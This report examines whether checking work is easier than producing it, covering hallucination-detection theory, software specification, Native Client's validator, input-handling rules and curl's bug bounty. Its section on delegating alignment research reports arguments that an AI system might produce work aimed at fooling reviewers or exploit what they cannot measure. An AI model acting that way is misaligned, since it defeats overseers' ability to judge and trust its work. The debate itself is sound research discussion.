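The stronger impossibility result concerns a producer's whole output. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) let *G* be the set of everything a language model can output, and say that the model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside the target. A detector receives examples from the target, as in Gold's game. At each step it can also make finitely many queries about whether an item belongs to *G* or to a given candidate, and it then classifies the model as hallucinating or not. It succeeds if, for every target, every order of examples and every *G*, its classifications are correct from some step on.

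Karbasi and colleagues proved that a collection has such a detector exactly when a learner can identify the target in that collection. In the integer example, no detector can reliably judge a producer who may output any integer. She makes no mistakes if the target is *Z*, but she does make mistakes if there is a cut-off. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports a mistake, which it must do because the target could be *L*₀. He then adds −1 and continues upward until the detector reports a mistake again, which it must do because the target could be *L*₁. If he repeats this forever, he lists every integer, so the target is *Z* and the producer was never wrong, but the detector has reported mistakes infinitely many times.

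The general proof shows how to build a detector from a program that identifies the target, and how to build such a program from a detector. In the first case, the detector takes the program's current guess and tests more and more items, looking for one that is in *G* but not in the guessed set. In the second, a learner runs the detector on each candidate as if it were a producer's output, and guesses the earliest candidate that contains all the examples and that the detector passes. The examples eventually rule out any earlier candidate that lacks part of the target, and the detector eventually flags any that includes items outside it. The learner then settles on the target, because it passes both tests.

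Karbasi and colleagues take this as a strong indication that detection is even harder in practice, because their model leaves out complications such as corrupted examples, prompts and limited computing power. But the model also makes detection harder in some ways. The detector never sees a wrong item labelled as wrong, it has to work for every possible producer, and a single invalid item among infinitely many counts as hallucination. A fact-checker, by contrast, can look things up and may be satisfied with catching most errors. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a less demanding detector that would only report whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold.

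### Adding labelled mistakes

The result changes if the detector also sees invalid items. In a second version of the model, the adversary lists every item in the domain, valid or not, and labels each one correctly. The detector reports a mistake once the list includes an item labelled invalid that the producer could output, and reports none until then. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this method works for every countable collection.

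Suppose a producer outputs every integer. If the target is *L*₃, the adversary eventually lists −4 as invalid, and the detector then rejects her output. If the target is *Z*, every integer is valid, so the adversary never lists one as invalid, and the detector is right to accept her output from the start.

Even so, a pass is never final, because the next label might expose a mistake. Someone also has to validate the items in order to label them. The authors see their theorem as support for training methods in which people rate a model's outputs. It does support using labelled mistakes, but they leave open how many a detector needs and whether it could cope with some wrong labels.

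### What a safe generator leaves out

A producer who outputs only positive integers never makes a mistake, but if the target is *Z* she leaves out 0 and all the negative numbers. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a language model that outputs only "I am a language model", and so never hallucinates but isn't very useful.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm may generate from smaller and smaller parts of the target, and asked whether every successful method has to give up breadth. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* answers this for several definitions of breadth. The strictest, *exact breadth*, requires that from some step on, the generator can output every valid item not yet listed and nothing invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this is possible only where a learner can identify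 the target.

The link makes sense because a generator's set of possible outputs can also serve as a test of validity. If the set contains every unlisted valid item and nothing else, anyone who can look items up in it can recognise the valid ones. But if the generator leaves out some valid items, a checker who uses its outputs as her test will wrongly reject those items.

A looser standard, *approximate breadth*, lets the generator miss finitely many valid items, and can sometimes be met when exact breadth cannot. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and, for each positive integer, the set of all the others. If 7 hasn't appeared yet, it might be missing from the target or it might appear later, so no learner can always identify the target. But after *t* examples, a generator can offer every number above *t* that hasn't appeared. Once *t* reaches the missing number,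 if there is one, everything the generator offers is valid and it leaves out only finitely many valid numbers.

In the cut-off example, even approximate breadth is impossible. Each *L*ᵢ leaves out infinitely many members of *Z*. To cover nearly all of *Z*, a generator would have to output numbers far below the lowest example, but an adversary can keep choosing examples consistent with a cut-off that makes some of those numbers invalid.

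Approximate breadth also becomes harder if the generator must eventually stop changing what it offers. In the example with the missing number, the generator never stops, because *t* keeps rising. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that under this requirement, approximate breadth is possible only where a learner can identify the target, as is true of exact breadth.

Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found that requiring validity can reduce breadth, using a more lenient definition. In their setting, the examples stop and the generator continues alone. It may then make finitely many mistakes, and items already given as examples or output by the generator count toward its coverage. For some collections of regular languages, no generator can meet even this definition.

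Researchers then looked for kinds of breadth that are easier to achieve, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe two attempts from 2025. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei let a generator miss infinitely many valid items and measure how densely its outputs cover the target. Charlotte Peale, Vinod Raman and Omer Reingold instead require the outputs to represent certain groups of items in the right proportions.

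How much the lost breadth matters depends on what the buyer wants. Someone who just needs a sorting routine that works loses nothing if the producer avoids unfamiliar designs, but a cautious producer may never offer an unusual design to a buyer who needs one.

### When prediction is easier than generation

Identifying a target is a demanding test of whether someone can recognise valid items, because it requires naming the rule. Prediction requires only judging items, which is closer to a checker's daily work. In one common version, the predictor sees an item, says whether it is valid, and learns the right answer before the next item arrives. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) compared generation with prediction in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* and found that each can be possible where the other is not.

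Generation can be possible even when validation is not. Suppose every even number is valid, while each odd number may be valid or not, independently of the others. A producer who outputs only even numbers is always right. But a predictor who has learned which of a thousand odd numbers are valid still can't tell whether the next one is.

For the reverse case, suppose the candidates are infinite sets that come in numbered pairs. The two sets in pair *n* share exactly *n* items, and neither shares any with sets in other pairs. A predictor can call every item invalid until someone corrects her. The correction reveals which pair contains the target, so she can then pick one of the two sets and assume it is the target until someone corrects her again. She makes at most two mistakes.

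No number of examples fixed in advance guarantees that a generator who sees only valid examples will succeed. If she has seen 100 items, they may be the only 100 that the two sets in pair 100 share. Any new item she outputs is then missing from at least one of those sets, and that set may be the target. The predictor's advantage comes partly from corrections, which the generator doesn't get.

The generator still succeeds eventually, because the 101st different example reveals which of the two sets is the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees eventual success for any countable collection of infinite sets, so the only possible failure is that no single number of different examples is enough for every target.

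### Deadlines, memory and computing power

Success in the limit puts no bound on how many examples a generator may need. For a finite collection of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a fixed bound. It is the largest number of items shared by any group of candidates that have only finitely many items in common. Once the generator has seen more distinct examples than that, the candidates that still fit must share infinitely many items, and it can safely output any of those items.

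For identification, no fixed number of examples is always enough, even with two candidates. Suppose one is the set of all strings of letters and the other is the set of strings with an even number of letters. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the next string may have an odd length.

For infinite collections, Charikar and Pabbaraju found an algorithm whose deadline depends on the collection and the target but not on the order of the examples. It goes through the candidates that fit the examples and keeps only the items they share, skipping any candidate that would leave finitely many. It therefore has to determine whether a group of sets has infinitely many items in common. They also proved that no program can meet such deadlines in general, even with just two candidates, if it can only check whether a given item belongs to a given candidate.

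Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm needs only questions of that simpler kind. It compares candidates on a finite stretch of items, which it lengthens as it goes. But there is no limit on how many questions it may need at each step, and it must take into account every example so far. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies generators with limited memory.

Examples also rarely come from an adversary who chooses the worst possible order. *On the Limits of Language Generation* instead considers examples drawn at random from the target. Kalavasis and colleagues found that breadth is still impossible wherever a learner can't identify the target, at least for a large class of generators, including any that build text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as current language models do. If breadth isn't required, the chance that a suitable generator makes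 a mistake falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

The speed of that fall depends on the target and on how likely each example is to be drawn. The learner knows neither, and so can't use the result to work out how many examples are enough. None of these theorems measures how often a deployed model makes mistakes or how well it catches them.

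## Outsourced software: what the buyer must know before checking

The learning models always had a definite set of valid items, even when nobody could name it, but people who buy software often haven't decided which programs would count as valid. A commenter in the 2024 thread imagined building an app and outsourcing one part. The contractor sends back a large piece of C code, and the buyer wants to know whether it does what she wants and whether it has security holes.

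Vendors of formal verification tools offer to answer both questions. The tools try to prove mathematically that code meets a written specification, but the commenter doubted that they help much in practice. Writing the specification in the tool's language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and buyers often don't understand what they want well enough to specify it exactly. Any proof also rests on assumptions, for example that the compiler translates the code correctly, and the commenter expected a security expert to be very suspicious of those assumptions. If the buyer reads the code herself instead, she may find that the contractor used a design she doesn't understand.

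### Specifying a file upload

Suppose the buyer runs a small accounting firm and wants clients to upload documents through its website. Her specification is one sentence: "When a client uploads a PDF of up to 10 MB, save it in that client's folder under the name the client gave it." She tests the contractor's code by uploading a file called receipts.pdf, and the file appears in the right folder.

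The sentence leaves out what the routine should refuse. A routine that saves files of any size and type would meet it, but a stranger could then fill the firm's disk, or upload a program and perhaps get the server to run it.

The sentence also contradicts itself. In a file path, two dots usually mean "go up one folder". If a client called Birch names a file "../ash/return.pdf", the routine can't both use that name and keep the file in Birch's folder. The simplest code joins the folder and the name, so it saves the file in Ash's folder and overwrites any return.pdf that Ash has already sent. Even if the website's form never sends such a name, an attacker can send one without using the form.

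A fuller specification might read:

1. Only a logged-in client can upload, and only to that client's own folder.
2. If a file is larger than 10 MB or fails a stated test for being a PDF, the routine saves nothing and tells the client why.
3. The routine makes up its own name for each stored file and keeps the client's name only as a label.
4. A new file never replaces an old one, even if both have the same label.
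5. If the connection drops during an upload, the routine deletes the part that arrived.
6. Only that client and the firm's staff can open the file, and the server never runs it as a program.
7. Whatever anyone sends, the routine writes only to the memory set aside for it.

The accountant could name some of these requirements if someone asked her. She knows that clients mustn't see each other's tax returns and that the firm mustn't lose a document. She probably wouldn't think of having the routine choose the file names or of stopping the server from running the files, because those requirements come from knowing how people attack websites. The memory requirement comes from knowing that C doesn't check whether data fits into the space reserved for it. If the contractor reserved 64 characters for the file name and someone sends 300, the extra characters can overwrite whatever is next to that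 space in memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take over the program.

Even the longer version isn't exact enough for a formal tool, which would also need definitions of a client, a folder and a dropped connection. The list is already about as long as the simplest C code that joins the folder and the name and writes the file, which takes about ten lines. Code that meets all seven requirements would be longer. Still, the commenter's estimate of the cost looks plausible for jobs that involve users, files and attackers.

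The estimate looks too high for sorting, because a one-line specification is enough. The commenter gave no measurements for either kind of job. A specification is also more worthwhile if the buyer can use it to judge several submissions.

### Missing specifications and unfamiliar designs

Suppose the accountant can program and writes the upload routine herself, but has never heard of the trick with two dots. She joins the folder and the file name, and her routine has the same hole as the contractor's. She understands every line, so she is sure it works. A requirement she doesn't know about therefore causes trouble whether she writes the routine or checks it, and keeping to methods she understands doesn't protect her.

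An unfamiliar design causes a programmer trouble only when someone else wrote the routine or she has forgotten how her own code works. With the stranger's sorting routine, she knew exactly what the code had to do but couldn't see whether the two loops did it. In the earlier notation, *P* was settled but *x* lay outside *S*. When the specification is missing, she hasn't settled what *P* is. Only the unfamiliar design gives a producer the advantage that the 2024 comment described.

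A clear explanation of the two loops could bring the sorting routine into *S*. But whether to keep both files when two have the same name is the accountant's decision, so she can't get the answer from an explanation of the upload code.

Writing code can make a missing requirement easier to notice. Someone writing the step that saves the file has a chance to ask what should happen if a file with that name already exists. A buyer who receives the finished code may never learn that the contractor had to decide this.

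People can sometimes reject work without a specification. One commenter described a customer who gives a programmer vague criteria for an app, asks how the result works, and concludes after a long discussion that it isn't what he wants. He may be right and still not know what to ask for instead.

Someone else's code is also easier to judge when the checker can see more of the plan behind it. One programmer in the 2024 thread gets lost if a colleague takes over partway through a task, but can usually approve the colleague's finished work in much less time than it would take to write. The same programmer often can't tell whether the feature was the right one to build without knowing the plan for the whole project.

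### The refrigerator and the office chair

A buyer who wants the refrigerator that best serves her long-term values has no specification at all. The commenter with the C code, who also gave this example, couldn't write a test for it even with a simulation of the buyer down to the quantum level, because neither her stated values nor her choices are the same as her long-term values. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help either, because the buyer couldn't tell whether its assumptions about her values were right.

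The commenter who objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem compared it with counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Most experts think this counting is too hard for NP, but it can be done slowly by trying every assignment, whereas nobody can describe even a slow procedure for choosing the refrigerator. If someone could write a fast program that scored refrigerators by the buyer's values, the problem would become easy, because she could score every model and take the best.

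The refrigerator example shows that a buyer may be unable to judge a purchase, but it doesn't show that making the product is easier than judging it. Someone who built her own refrigerator would be as unsure as a buyer whether it served her long-term values.

The example of the office chair that gives its owner a sore neck has the same limitation, since someone who built her own chair could get a sore neck too. A commenter who defended checking listed things that people can judge but couldn't make, such as a watertight bottle and a grinder that grinds pepper. Some properties of a chair are also easy to check, such as whether it has a backrest or sharp parts. Wentworth agreed that buyers can outsource whatever is easy to check, but he objected that the easily checked properties rarely include everything that matters to the buyer.

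Wentworth also argued that makers have little reason to fix a flaw that buyers don't notice, because it doesn't affect what they buy. If the contractor spends a day on the upload routine, closing a hole the accountant has never heard of, his bill is higher but she sees no improvement.

Another commenter wasn't worried about hidden flaws, because a buyer has limited time for each decision and just wants the item to make life better. That is reasonable for a chair, but less so for the upload routine, where one security hole could expose every client's tax return.

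### Buying what you couldn't make

Christiano made the general case for delegation in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He read Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, as saying that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that experience in research and development shows that checking is much easier than generating in virtually every domain.

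When someone in the comments asked for examples of work that is easier to check than to produce, another commenter listed computer science papers, physics theories, computer chips and software. They said a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she couldn't have come up with, and someone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can find out whether it works. They said software is easier to check than to write if you can use the program, get clear explanations of what the programmer did and why, and have the programmer write good tests.

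Explanations help the buyer understand unfamiliar designs, and using a program may remind her of requirements she forgot. But the accountant could use the upload routine for a year before anyone sends a file name with two dots in it, and the contractor's tests will include such a name only if he thought of it.

Using the whole app may also not show which part is at fault. The commenter with the C code imagined a product that works only if a hundred workers all do their parts correctly. If it fails, the worker who built one backup connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether he did his part correctly.

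The same commenter's experience with papers was less encouraging. Someone who reads a paper about inflammation during skull surgery can look for made-up data, but may not be able to tell from that paper alone whether the result is right. The person whose reply listed the examples had already acknowledged that checking a machine learning paper may require the code or an independent replication. Even mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years. These difficulties make a quick reading less reliable, but they don't make checking a paper harder than writing one.

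Another objection in the 2022 comments was that the hard part in most fields is working out which questions to ask, which takes expertise. For example, a non-hacker can't tell who the good hackers are. Someone replied that checking whether a particular hack works is still easier than inventing it. That is true, but a buyer also needs to know whether other people will be able to read and change the code later, and a non-expert may not think to ask.

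Wentworth developed this objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince her that this is impossible. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main limit on what she can delegate. Her ignorance also makes it harder to choose an expert, because telling a real one from a confident fraud takes some expertise.

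Wentworth's real-life example is his uncle, who is in the septic business and hired someone to make a simple app for keeping track of customers. The app is slow and buggy. Simon Fischer, a commenter, pointed out that you don't need to be able to code to notice that. Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed, though perhaps not how bad the app was compared with what a good developer would have made. But his uncle couldn't tell which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to pay one after another to build the whole app until he found a good one.

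Jonathan Paulson objected that people often successfully delegate work they couldn't do themselves. For example, nobody, including Tim Cook, could design an iPhone alone. Wentworth replied that such delegation usually succeeds because the buyer could have done any single piece of the work, because the product is fairly standard, or because the real goal is only to keep up appearances. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done nearly any piece of the iPhone's design, and that Boeing, which has nobody comparable, probably makes planes that are "wildly suboptimal".

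This reply makes his position hard to test, because he can accept that a product works and still say that an expert buyer would have got a better one. A plane can be much worse than the best possible design and still be well worth buying.

The commenter DirectedEvolution gave a better account of when a non-expert can delegate. Landing astronauts on the moon was hard, but it was easy to see that they had landed and come home. President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that managed it, even if he didn't know how to build a rocket. This works if a non-expert can judge the overall result, the offer is believable and large enough, and some group of experts can do the job. On this view, the uncle should have paid for results rather than effort, though he may not have been able to describe the results he wanted.

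The moon landing shows that buyers don't need to understand a design when success is plain to see. The accountant can't rule out security holes this way, because no number of successful uploads would show that there are none.

Checking a refrigerator or chair is easier than making one, and that is often enough for the buyer, because a flaw she misses usually costs less than building her own would. It isn't enough when nobody can check an essential property. Wentworth argued that the hard-to-check property then becomes the main bottleneck, because buyers can outsource the properties that are easy to check.

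### Delegating alignment research

The dispute began over whether people can hand alignment research to AI systems. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action the model has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's inner workings and finds that it is only calculating what text usually follows such a question, not trying to deceive them, so their boss decides that they can trust the answer.

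The boss has checked the wrong property. The model isn't lying, but its answer has no particular connection to how people will feel about the results. Like the accountant, the team left out a requirement it needed. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, and argues that trial and error can't correct them if nobody notices that anything went wrong.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people can't recognise a good idea when they see one, they can't solve alignment on their own either. The accountant would have the same problem if she wrote the upload routine herself and left the same hole in it. Byrnes's reply is strong if the difficulty is a missing specification, because that hampers people whether or not they delegate. Wentworth answered that people who want to delegate alignment usually haven't tried to understand it very deeply.

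Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, said this didn't describe him. He thinks people should do alignment research directly now, partly so that they are better able to automate it later. He also argued that if today's researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with the help of many AI systems of roughly human ability. Wentworth gives similar advice. He thinks the best way to prepare to delegate alignment research is to learn more about its hard parts. He argues that even incomplete knowledge helps, much as the accountant would be safer if she had heard of just one common attack.

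Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, later reviewed Wentworth's post and found it not charitable enough. She thinks delegation can have some value because understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, she argued, someone who solved alignment could not convince others. A commenter in another discussion feared that convincing people would be too easy, because informal arguments can look good while hiding flaws. Both can be right, because an argument that is easier to follow than to invent can still be easy to accept by mistake.

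Accepting bad research is a greater danger here than rejecting good research. One commenter noted that reviewers who reject too many good proposals can compensate by using more computing power to generate others. Generating more proposals doesn't undo the harm of acting on a bad one. The commenter thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal, but didn't rule it out for the first AI systems that can do useful alignment research.

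Reviewers are also more likely to accept faulty work when its producer is aiming for their approval. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argued that evaluation is no easier than generation when the main problem is work that fools reviewers well. Another replied that recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but about as hard in fields that rest on complicated judgments. A third noted that people have compared alignment to philosophy, where vague concepts seem to make evaluation harder.

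In the 2022 comments, a defender of checking argued that even a producer who only wants approval will usually do good work. If you try your hardest to make computer hardware that people will think is useful, you will typically make useful hardware. A convincing fake is much harder to make. If someone else explains why it is a fake, buyers can recognise a good explanation more easily than the producer could make the fake.

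This is persuasive for hardware because buyers can test it, but they can't yet test a plan for controlling AI systems that nobody has built. The commenter aysja pointed out under Wentworth's 2023 post that a capable system could exploit anything about a proposed solution that people can't measure or don't understand. *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats evaluation problems as a possible barrier to automation, but adds that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

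One commenter in the 2024 thread argued that delegating alignment research to AI makes sense however hard the results are to check. Suppose people have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and must align systems four times as smart. If the existing systems are aligned, using them for the research surely improves the odds. If they aren't, people have already failed, and doing the research without AI is unlikely to change much. The argument is weaker for misaligned systems. People who are still unsure about their systems may have time to stop, but they could wrongly continue because of research those systems produced.

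## Limiting what may be submitted and rejecting the rest

A checker who can't judge a piece of work can send it back and ask for something clearer. This is the strongest reply to the claim that validation is the harder job. Although she doesn't choose what is submitted, she can accept only work she understands, just as the person producing it can stick to what they understand.

The buyer in the sand pile example limits what she accepts by asking for a taller pile instead of measuring a borderline one. A buyer who does this will reject some valid items, but she will soon get another if they are easy to make, as sand piles and sorting routines are.

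### Work that only seems clear

A commenter in the 2024 thread thought hard-to-check work wasn't very risky when the reviewer is unsure whether it is correct, because she can reject it or ask for an explanation. The risky cases are those where she feels sure but has overlooked something.

Rejecting unclear work doesn't protect her in the risky cases, because she wrongly believes the item is in *S* and so has no reason to reject it.

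The accountant's upload routine is one of these cases. If she can program, she understands every line, so she accepts the code, including the flaw that lets one client overwrite another's tax return. Asking for simpler code wouldn't have helped, because the simplest version has the same flaw.

The 2024 commenter guessed that such mistakes are rare with a good reviewer, though some bugs still get through. In the 2022 thread, the commenter with the sand pile admitted that someone could hide a subtle trick in a program that looks obviously fine. But he expected that someone else could point out the trick, and that he would then see his mistake. He asked for a counterexample, a flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out.

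The reply was that people mostly wouldn't notice such counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. This is correct, but it isn't evidence that they are common either. The Underhanded C Contest, for which programmers have written code that looks innocent and misbehaves, is a better test than the obfuscated C contests that the person replying suggested. Obfuscated programs look baffling, so a careful reviewer would reject them.

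### How Native Client checks a stranger's program

A checker can rely less on feeling that she understands an item by publishing exact rules for what she will accept. The rules work best if a simple program can test whether an item obeys them, and if every item that obeys them has the property she needs. Producers then have to fit their work to the rules.

Google did this with Native Client, a system for running programs from any website inside a browser at nearly full speed. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes how the system checks each program before running it. The programs are machine code for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. The property *P* is that a program can't escape its sandbox, the memory and services that Native Client allows it to use.

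x86 code is hard to check because its instructions vary in length and nothing marks where each one begins. For example, the five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 are an instruction to store the number 32,973. But if the processor starts at the second byte, it reads CD 80, which on Linux is a call to the operating system. A checker reading the code from the beginning would find only a harmless number. The computer scientist Greg Morrisett told The Register (2011) that checking every possible reading of x86 code was infeasible, and that the trick was to force the instructions into a certain alignment.

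Native Client accepts a program only if it follows seven rules, which in plain words are:

1. Nothing can change the code once it is in memory.
2. The program's addresses start at zero, and its code starts 64 kilobytes later.
3. Any jump to an address that the program works out while running uses a prescribed pair of instructions.
4. Padding with at least one "halt" instruction fills the space after the code.
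5. No instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary, and neither does the prescribed pair.
6. Someone who reads the code from the start, one instruction after another, will come to every valid instruction.
7. Any jump to an address written into the code lands on a valid instruction.

The checking program, or validator, reads the code once from start to finish and records where each instruction begins. It rejects the code if it finds a forbidden instruction, such as a call to the operating system, or an instruction that crosses a boundary. It then checks the jumps whose destinations are written into the code, and rejects the code if any of them leads somewhere that isn't on its list of permitted destinations, such as the middle of B8 CD 80 00 00.

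The validator can't determine in advance where the other jumps will go, so the first instruction of the prescribed pair rounds the destination down to a multiple of 32, and the second makes the jump. For example, a computed address of 70,000 becomes 69,984. Because no instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary, every multiple of 32 within the code is the start of an instruction that the validator has already read. The program can't skip the rounding by jumping directly to the second instruction, because the validator leaves that address off its list and the pair never straddles a boundary, so the second instruction never starts at a multiple of 32.

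Yee and colleagues use this to prove that a program never leaves the instructions the validator has read. The processor can reach an instruction by continuing from the previous one, by jumping to a destination written in the program, or by jumping to a computed destination. In each case it lands on an instruction from the validator's list. The hidden bytes CD 80 may still be in the program, but the processor never runs them as an instruction. The validator also doesn't need to inspect every memory access, because the processor's hardware confines the program to its region of memory.

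All this takes fewer than 600 statements of C, which compile to about 6,000 bytes. On a laptop of the time, the validator checked 35.7 megabytes of code in 1.2 seconds. Google also didn't need to trust the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code, because the validator rejects any output that breaks a rule. The team changed fewer than 1,000 lines of an existing compiler and its companion tools to make them produce code that follows the rules.

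The validator checks only whether the code follows the rules. Code that follows them stays inside the sandbox, but the validator also rejects many programs that would have stayed inside. It therefore doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can decide, for every program, whether it would ever escape.

### What the rules cost and where they failed

The validator rejects many harmless programs. For example, it forbids the instruction that x86 programs normally use to return from a routine, so it rejects almost everything an ordinary compiler produces. The programmer can usually just recompile. Yee and colleagues adapted a video decoder of about 11,000 lines by adding about twenty.

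Other losses are harder to recover. A Native Client program can't open files on the user's disk, start other programs or connect freely to the network. It can't rewrite its own code while running, and it can't recover from hardware errors such as accessing forbidden memory. On a standard set of 16 test programs, the rules slowed execution by less than 5% on average and 13% at worst. They also made the programs larger, by up to 57.5%.

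The validator's developers could also be wrong about what was safe to accept. Early tests exposed critical defects in the validator. Some test programs made the whole computer hang because of flaws in the processor, and the team stopped this by accepting fewer of the optional bytes that can precede an instruction. They also added a second sandbox outside the first in case the first failed. A 2009 Google contest found more bugs, according to The Register, though by 2011 Morrisett considered the system "pretty robust". A small validator can still have errors, but people can review and test 600 statements far more thoroughly than every program on the web.

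The validator doesn't check whether a program does its job, so a photo editor that ruins every photo can pass. The rules make one property easy to check, and the user has to judge the rest by other means.

### Coding rules and Markdown

Programmers also impose rules on their own code. MISRA C is a set of rules for C that began in the car industry, and SPARK is a restricted version of Ada, designed so that tools can prove things about programs. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed the "Power of Ten", ten rules for safety-critical code. Among other things, they ban recursion, require a fixed upper limit on every loop that is supposed to end, and limit each function to about a page.

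A program with no recursion and a limit on every loop must eventually stop, so the checker only has to confirm that the limits are there. But these restrictions make some tasks more awkward to program. For example, the natural way to search a folder that contains other folders is recursive, so a programmer who follows Holzmann's rules has to keep her own list of folders still to search and decide in advance how long it can get.

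The stranger's sorting routine from the start of this report could also follow these rules. It has two short loops, each with an obvious limit, so a checker can see at once that it stops. Checking that it sorts correctly still takes more work, because coding rules like these make a program easier to judge only for the properties they were designed around.

Websites that let people post comments have a similar problem with HTML, the language of web pages. Most HTML is harmless, but even an image can carry a script that runs if the image fails to load. That script may be able to act as whoever is viewing the page. One commenter in the 2022 thread pointed out that most sites avoid separating harmless HTML from harmful HTML by accepting a simpler format, such as Markdown, in which asterisks around a word make it italic.

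The site then writes the HTML itself from a few constructions that its programmers understand, so it has the producer's advantage and doesn't have to judge a stranger's HTML. It still has to turn off raw HTML, which standard Markdown allows, and refuse links that contain scripts. Commenters lose most of HTML's features, though few would have used them.

The same commenter noted that sites do let some people, such as their own employees, write HTML directly. The checks on these people are weaker and rely partly on good intent, since an employee who adds something harmful can be fired or sued.

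### Postel's advice and the case against it

For decades, Internet engineers followed advice that partly conflicts with placing strict limits on input. Thomson (2018), in *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, quotes the version associated with Jon Postel, who edited many early Internet standards: "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". Under this advice, senders should keep to a narrow, well-understood set of messages, but receivers should cope with a much larger set than the standard describes.

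There was a good reason for this advice. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) point out in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that the advice in the early Internet Protocol specification comes just after an admission that people might interpret the document differently. When a standard is ambiguous and the network is new, a program that refuses every unexpected message may not be able to communicate with any other program.

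Researchers in language-theoretic security, who treat the set of valid inputs as a formal language, object that a lenient receiver has to interpret faulty messages. Two programs may interpret the same message differently, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Suppose the accountant's website deletes "../" from file names instead of rejecting names that contain it. If an attacker sends "....//ash/return.pdf", deleting the "../" in the middle leaves "../ash/return.pdf", the very name the deletion was meant to prevent. Rejecting any name containing "../" would have stopped the attack.

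These researchers recommend checking the whole input against an exact definition before processing it, and choosing a format simple enough for this check. If a format is as expressive as a programming language, Rice's theorem applies to the input as well. Even with the much simpler grammars that define most programming languages' syntax, no program can always decide whether two of them allow the same inputs. It can therefore be impossible to confirm in general that a filter and the program behind it accept the same inputs as valid.

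*Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9413, makes a different argument about how leniency affects a network over time. If receivers tolerate a mistake, the developer who made it has little reason to fix it. More programs come to depend on the mistake, and everyone who writes a new receiver has to tolerate it too. Thomson and Schinazi say networks tend to settle into one of two stable states, with most programs either strict or lenient. Developers joining a strict network have to fix their errors before other programs will communicate with theirs, while those joining a lenient one have to tolerate the errors that existing programs tolerate.

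One of their examples concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A program opens a connection by sending a message that can include a list of optional items. Some widely used servers closed the connection if the last item was empty, although the standard allowed it. Programmers couldn't get all the servers fixed, so they made sure their messages never ended that way. This workaround turned the servers' bug into an unofficial rule that was stricter than the standard, so strictness helps only if receivers enforce the standard itself.

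RFC 9413 keeps the parts of Postel's principle that concern surviving software defects and attacks, but says that tolerating unexpected input is "no longer considered best practice in all scenarios". It doesn't tell receivers to reject everything that is slightly wrong, and it is milder than Thomson's 2018 draft, whose file name included "postel-was-wrong". Its advice depends on people being able to update their software, which isn't possible for some devices. Thomson and Schinazi accept temporary workarounds, and they think flexible formats can make sense when ordinary people write the input, as with HTML.

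Complete rejection is sometimes too drastic. Networks use a protocol called BGP to tell one another which routes they can carry traffic along. The original standard required a network that received an invalid update to reset its whole connection with the sender. Many networks instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted this practice and gave exact rules for different errors. The receiver still doesn't have to guess what a faulty message meant, but one error no longer disrupts every other route.

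### curl and the cost of saying no

Native Client's validator can reject a program in a fraction of a second. A person needs more time for each rejection, so a producer who can submit work with little effort can use up a checker's whole day. This happened to curl, a free data-transfer program included in many systems, such as Apple's.

From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that fell below 5%, so the maintainers had to read more than twenty reports to find one vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. Stenberg blamed the drop on a flood of worthless AI-written reports, worse work by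 people, and reporters who cared more about finding fault than about helping.

Some reports took a long time to disprove. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, described a week that began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but the team worked for "a good while" before concluding that none was a vulnerability.

Stenberg tried to limit who could submit. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four said yes before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The form and the bans were both weak because the maintainers couldn't easily tell whether a reporter was obeying the rule.

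The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Some people had suggested charging a small fee for each report instead. Stenberg preferred to drop the reward, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

Proposed changes to curl's code caused much less trouble. About 200 automated jobs check each one, and nobody on the team has to look at it until it passes them. The team had no comparable filter for written claims that the existing code has a flaw.

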